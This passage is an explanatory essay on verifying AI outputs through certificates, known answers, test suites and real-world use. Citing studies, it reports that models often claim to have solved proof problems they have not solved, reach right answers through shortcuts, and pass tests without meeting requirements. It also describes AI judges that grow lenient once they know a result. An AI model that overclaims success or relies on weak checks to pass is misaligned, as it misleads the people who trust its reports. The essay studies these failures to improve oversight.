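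The paper also claims that this is the smallest example, which the equation alone can't establish. To check that claim, a reader has to rule out more than ten million combinations of smaller numbers. A modern laptop can do that, but the reader must then trust the search program.

### Certificates

In computer science, a *certificate*, or *witness*, is an object that makes a claim easy to check. Lander and Parkin's numbers are a certificate that Euler's conjecture is false. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys programs that output a certificate with every answer. Such a program, called a *certifying algorithm*, takes an input x and returns an answer y and a witness w. A separate, simpler program called a *checker* accepts the answer only if w establishes that y is correct for x.

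Mehlhorn's lecture slides, also called *Certifying Algorithms*, give the example of colouring a network with two colours so that connected points always differ. This is like seating guests at two tables so that no two who have quarrelled sit together. If a seating plan exists, the program returns it, and the checker compares it with the list of quarrels. If none exists, the program returns a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with both neighbours. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, but because their number is odd, the last would end up at the same table as the first. The ring therefore rules out every seating plan without anyone having to try them.

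The user still has to trust the checker and the argument about odd rings, but both are short. Rizkallah notes in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that checkers are simple enough for people to verify formally, even when the programs they check are not. Mehlhorn adds that a developer could keep the main program secret and publish only the checker. Likewise, people can safely use a certificate from an AI model they know nothing about. A formal proof is also a certificate, and the kernel is its checker.

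### Matching a known answer

Many tests of AI models compare the model's final answer with a reference answer that people already have. If the reference answer is right, a matching answer is right too. These tests are useful for measuring how good a model is, but they can't certify a new result, because someone must already know the answer.

A match also doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the first wrong step in solutions by 12 language models with public weights. The table covers only solutions with the right final answer.

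| Problem set | Solutions with the right answer | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 51.8% |

These solutions were short, averaging five to nine steps. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions they collected, mostly because the experts couldn't agree. The experts disagreed more often about flawed solutions, so the true shares may have been higher.

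A few months later, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. By then, leading models were doing about as well as top human contestants in competitions that require only numerical answers. But when experts graded the proofs, the best model earned 30% of the points and seven of the 11 earned less than 5%. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They often generalized from a pattern in small cases without proof, which can still earn full marks in a contest that grades only answers.

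The best models have since closed this gap on competition problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two contests graded on final answers and 98% on the proofs of the 2026 USA olympiad. Claude Opus 4.6 still had a large gap, with 78% on answers and 47% on proofs. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) says that the newer Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad under a standard that gives no points if any essential step is unproved.

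On harder questions, right answers can still come from shortcuts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions in which the model guesses, searches or extrapolates where the problem calls for a derivation. By their count, shortcuts produced 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, depending on the model. The highest figure was for GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison, while GPT-5.5 was at 21%.

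Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because their panel of language-model judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of the other solutions. But with those error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts if fewer than about 30% of solutions used them, so the figures are better read as rough estimates.

A shortcut doesn't always make the answer doubtful. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. This may not show the skill the question was meant to test, but the six primes must be right, because a whole number has only one factorization into primes. If a model guesses a general formula from three cases, its answer has no such guarantee.

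Models may also have become better at labeling their guesses. On questions that Dekoninck and colleagues drew from recent research papers in August 2026, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 wrong final answers and presented every one as a guess. It also never reported success in 168 attempts to prove false statements. An answer that the model doesn't label as a guess is therefore more credible than it would have been in 2025. But 13 cases are too few to rule out that the model presents as many as a fifth of its wrong answers confidently.

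### Passing a set of tests

People often test a program on inputs whose correct results they know. If 300 randomly chosen inputs all give the right result, they can be 95% confident that the program fails on less than about 1% of inputs of that kind, but they learn much less about other kinds. Euler's conjecture would have passed more than ten million tests on small numbers before failing on the numbers Lander and Parkin found.

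*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had a coding agent examine 20,375 programs written for programming problems. The agent found 589 buggy programs that the official tests had accepted. Adding four other agents raised the total to at least 906.

Planting errors can show what a set of tests misses, just as it can with human reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing plausible but wrong programs, such as one that handles only the common case, and keeping the tests that catch them. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) used this method to judge tests written by AI agents for 165 applications. Each faulty version violated one requirement, and even the best agent's tests caught just over half of these versions. When a model writes both a program and its tests, the program may therefore pass the tests without meeting the requirements.

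Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the popular benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass, while others rejected working programs for not following details that the instructions never mentioned. The best model had passed 80.3% of all the tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, where a pass is hard to interpret.

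### Success in later use

A result can also gain support when people use it and nothing goes wrong. This shows only that the result was good enough for those uses, as Voevodsky's false lemma was for years.

A single success may be very weak evidence that a model's advice is good. Suppose that 80% of patients with an illness recover on useless advice and 90% recover on good advice. If a doctor thinks the model's advice is equally likely to be good or useless, one recovery should raise her confidence that it is good from 50% to only 53%. Raising the odds tenfold would take about 20 recoveries in a row. An organization that uses the same kind of advice thousands of times can learn far more from the outcomes than a patient who uses it once.

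Software offers a partial measure of how well tests predict usefulness. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects' code. METR, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the automatic tests. The estimate is adjusted because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted. They rejected some AI-written changes for style, but others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't respond to feedback, so newer agents, or agents given feedback, might do better. The maintainers also judged only whether they would accept the changes, and nobody tracked how well the changes worked in use.

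### Results and steps compared

| | Approving every step | Checking only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost as the reasoning gets longer | Rises at least in proportion | Stays the same if the result is no larger |
| Needed in advance | Qualified readers and a standard for acceptable steps | A certificate, a known answer, good tests or time to wait |
| Errors that escape | Wrong steps that readers overlook, and relevant facts the argument omits | Bad reasoning behind a right answer, and faults the check doesn't cover |
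| What the reader learns | Reasons that may help with other problems | Whether this result passes |

The first row shows the main advantage of outcome checks. A reader would do the same arithmetic to check Lander and Parkin's numbers whether a model took five steps or five million to find them. The small risks from earlier steps don't add up, because the check doesn't rely on those steps.

The last row shows the drawback of checking only the result. The equation refutes Euler's conjecture without showing why it fails or whether it fails for other powers. In 1986 Noam Elkies found a method that produces infinitely many counterexamples for fourth powers. Mathematicians can study and extend a method in a way they can't with a single equation.

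Many conclusions, including most theorems about all whole numbers, can't be adequately checked from the result alone. A few claims that cover every possible case have short certificates, like the odd ring that rules out every seating plan. For most such claims, the only certificate anyone knows how to produce is a proof, and someone or something has to check its steps.

One-off decisions are hard to judge by their results. A company that follows a model's advice on a merger will see what happens next, but not what would have happened without the merger. Luck can make a bad decision turn out well or a good one turn out badly, and the company can't rule this out by repeating the merger under the same conditions.

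Claims about the distant future can't be checked before people have to rely on them. If a model predicts that a nuclear waste store will stay sealed for 10,000 years, nobody can wait to see whether it is right. People can test the model on shorter-term forecasts or test samples of the material, but they still need an argument that those results carry over to 10,000 years.

### Using both

When a certificate fully settles a claim, approving the steps that led to the claim gives no further reason to believe it. Checking both the steps and the result is more useful when the check of the result is only partial. A reader of a long derivation can put numbers into its formulas, as Brent did when he found that the two sides of a published identity disagreed. This can reveal a false formula even if every line of its derivation looks plausible. Reading the steps can reveal an unsupported generalization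 that happens to hold for all the numbers tried.

As with two readers, combining readers with tests helps less if both miss the same errors. Suppose readers approve 30% of the chains with false conclusions, and tests pass 10% of them. If the misses are independent, 3% get past both, but 10% do if the readers approve all the false ones that pass the tests. This overlap can happen if the same person wrote the tests and the readers' instructions and misunderstood what the program is for.

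In *ProcessBench*, fewer than 1% of solutions had a wrong final answer although experts approved every step. The experts had the correct answers and worked solutions beside them, so the two checks weren't independent, and the low rate doesn't show that checking the answer adds little to a careful reading. Readers of a new result don't have this help and would probably miss more errors.

Knowing the result can also make a judge less critical of the reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found this in language models that judge solutions. In one model, researchers could tell from its internal activity whether it was reading valid or invalid reasoning with about 89% accuracy. Accuracy fell below 50% for invalid solutions that had a valid answer and that the model approved. People may not be affected in the same way, but an organizer can easily guard against this by having reviewers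 judge the steps before they learn whether the result passed.
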